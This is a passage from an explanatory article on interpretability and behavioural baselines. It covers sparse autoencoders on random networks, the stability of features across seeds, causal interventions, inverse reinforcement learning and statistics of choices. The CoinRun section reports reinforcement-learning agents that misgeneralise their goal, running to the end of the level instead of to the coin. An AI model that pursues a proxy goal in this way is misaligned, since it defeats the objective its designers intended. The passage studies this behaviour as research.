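A closer look at the features shows a difference that these scores miss. In one random network, a feature was most active on the word "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

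−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each token's share of the activity. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers combined words into more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

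One possible reason why random networks contain such features is that text itself is sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences. Suppose that an input x equals Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and D is a table of directions. If a random layer multiplies x by a table of weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change but z does not, so an autoencoder may still be able to find it. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks can also make their input sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. If the first explanation is right, the pattern comes from the domain, and networks that keep different words distinct will tend to show it, trained or not.

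Other researchers questioned how much this result shows about autoencoders. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter pointed out that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so random networks get high scores for simple features. The same commenter quoted a similar control from 2023 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found many single-token features in a random one-layer model but could make little sense of the other features. Heap and colleagues say that they are criticising the scores, not claiming that autoencoders find nothing that training produced.

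### When the autoencoder is random instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This autoencoder accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in a Gemma model's activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary one. In a similar comparison, its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one.

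However, a limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this Gemma model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation. It also did worse at changing one fact in the model's answers without affecting others, though it matched the ordinary autoencoder on one test of how well single features identify concepts.

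Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features that generated the data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin finds problems with the usual tests too and recommends against using two measures from the most common set of benchmarks.

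Repeating the analysis can identify the more reliable features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 autoencoders trained on the same GPT-2 activations, with only the random seed changed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Features that almost always reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Those that almost never reappeared were more often about spelling fragments.

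Even these unstable features carried some information. Different runs found different features within nearly the same region of activation space, as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. The data determined the region but not the individual features. If a feature does reappear across runs, this shows that the autoencoders give consistent results for that network. It doesn't show that the network learned the feature, because the "Stark" feature might reappear just as reliably in a random network.

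### What a random network can refute

If a pattern is equally strong in an untrained network, its presence in the trained network is no evidence that training produced it. The trained network may still have learned something related that the test is too coarse to detect. BERT, for example, may have learned something about sentiment even though it did not beat the random networks on it. Its advantage over them grew in the later layers, and the test used only simple probes on averaged activations.

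The trained network may also *use* information that a random network merely passes on. Both can represent "small" and "large" differently, but only the trained one may rely on the difference to answer a question. A probe can't show whether a network uses the difference, because it only measures what information the activations contain. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

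Such interventions can leave several explanations open too, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with a tiny network. The network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output is still correct, which suggests that A computes it, but the same happens if we switch off A, which suggests that B does. Testing more inputs in the same way would not distinguish between "A alone", "B alone" and "both".

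A different intervention can distinguish between the explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "both". If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which "B alone" cannot explain. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A alone", which leaves only "both".

### The coin at the end of the level

Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

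In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels where a coin was always next to the wall at the end. The agents learned to reach the coin, but an observer could not tell from this whether they were pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because both goals would produce the same behaviour. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, agents often missed it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

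The more training levels had the coin placed at random, the less often the agents missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level also collected coins in the other 80 per cent. As with the red square, a different kind of example distinguished between two rules that both fit the ordinary examples.

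Scores in the new levels also need a baseline, because an agent running to the end will pick up some coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did 3.63 per cent better than its baseline when the coin had moved. The paper suggests that the agent may have learned only to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would improve its score even if it ignored the coin.

The same paper reports that another agent, ACE, generalised correctly after further practice without any reward on the new levels. ACE could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level were separate, but not which of them earned the reward. Its preference for the coin must therefore have come from somewhere else, presumably the design of the algorithm.

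Moving the coin also doesn't fully reveal what the standard agents learned. They might have learned to reach the final wall or just to keep moving right, and both rules predict the same behaviour in the new levels. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to separate the wall from the right-hand end.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Even if the agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour is usually consistent with many reward functions. If such an agent can enter room A, B or C and always chooses B, we can infer that B has the highest reward, but not whether A is better than C, no matter how many more times we watch it choose B.

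New choices would reveal more about the agent's preferences. We could close room B and see which of the other two the agent prefers. We could also offer it a choice between A and a lottery over B and C. Behaviour does not determine the scale of the rewards, so we can set C to 0 and B to 10. If the agent is indifferent between A and a 30 per cent chance of B (with C otherwise), then A must be worth 3.

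This calculation assumes that the agent maximises its expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without such an assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. We observe only the behaviour, π = p(R), and very different pairs can produce it:

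- The agent perfectly maximises a reward that it gets for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent perfectly minimises the opposite reward.
- The agent has no preferences and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce this behaviour.

We might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. But anyone who knows p and R can calculate π, so the shortest description of any pair satisfies

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

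where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. The explanation without preferences needs only a description of π and a few extra bits. No other explanation can therefore be much simpler than this one. A realistic account of a person's values and errors is probably more complex, because it also has to specify which actions were errors.

Observing more behaviour would not solve this problem, because every pair predicts it equally well. New choices or lotteries would not always help either, because a perfect minimiser with the opposite reward acts exactly like a maximiser in every environment. If describing the reversal takes five extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the maximiser by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and observing more behaviour will never change these odds.

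Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. One reply is that fairly modest assumptions go a long way. If we assume only that an agent chooses the better of two options more often than the worse one, we can rule out the minimiser. A common stronger assumption is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. With a factor β for how reliably the agent follows its preferences, the probability of choosing A over B is

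P(A) = σ(β(R_A − R_B)).

If the agent chooses A 80 per cent of the time, β(R_A − R_B) is ln 4, or about 1.39. As with prevalence and sensitivity, the data determine only the product, so the agent could have a strong preference that it follows unreliably or a weak one that it follows reliably.

An experimenter can separate the difference in reward from β by adding a known bonus to B. If the agent chooses A and B equally often when the bonus is 2, the original difference in reward was 2, and β is about 0.69. Assumptions and interventions work best together because the assumption rules out explanations that no choice could distinguish, and the intervention narrows down the rest. The result still depends on the assumption, which would fail if the agent did not value the bonus as the experimenter expected.

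### Eighty per cent compared with what?

Suppose a trained agent chooses option A over option B in 80 of 100 independent trials. Whether this is evidence that training taught it to prefer A depends on how often it would have chosen A without that training.

An untrained copy of the agent might choose A 78 per cent of the time, for example because of its design, so an observer who assumes a baseline of 50 per cent may be wrong. If the observer wants to infer a particular goal rather than an effect of training, the baseline should come from agents with other goals, and it may also be high if most goals favour A. The last column of the table compares the baseline with a true rate of 80 per cent, which fits the results best.

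| Baseline | Chance of at least 80 choices of A at the baseline rate | Likelihood ratio in favour of a rate of 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Less than one in a billion | About 230 million to 1 |
| 78% | About 37% | 1.13 to 1 |

With the higher baseline, the trials provide almost no evidence about whether training increased the preference. They would even count against some claims about learning, such as the claim that training made the agent choose A 95 per cent of the time, because the results favour the 78 per cent baseline over that claim by about a million to one.

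With more trials, an observer can tell whether a difference of two percentage points is real. About 1,700 trials would put the difference at two standard errors if the observer knows the baseline exactly, but each agent needs about 3,300 if the observer has to measure the baseline too. Even if the difference is real, training would account for only a small part of the preference, raising the log-odds of choosing A from 1.27 to 1.39. An observer who assumed a baseline of 50 per cent would have attributed all 1.39 to training.

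The preference is still real, and someone who only wants to predict the agent's next choice can use the 80 per cent figure without knowing where it came from. The baseline matters for explaining the preference and for predicting whether different training would change it.

A large change in how an agent chooses can also produce only a small difference from the baseline. Suppose the untrained agent always picks the first option, and A comes first in 78 of the 100 trials. After training, the agent ignores the order and chooses A 80 per cent of the time.

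| Agent | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when B is first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Trained | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The overall rates are almost equal, but training has replaced a preference for the first option with a preference for A. The 22 trials in which B comes first are enough to show this, because the untrained agent never chooses A in them, while the trained one chooses it about 18 times.
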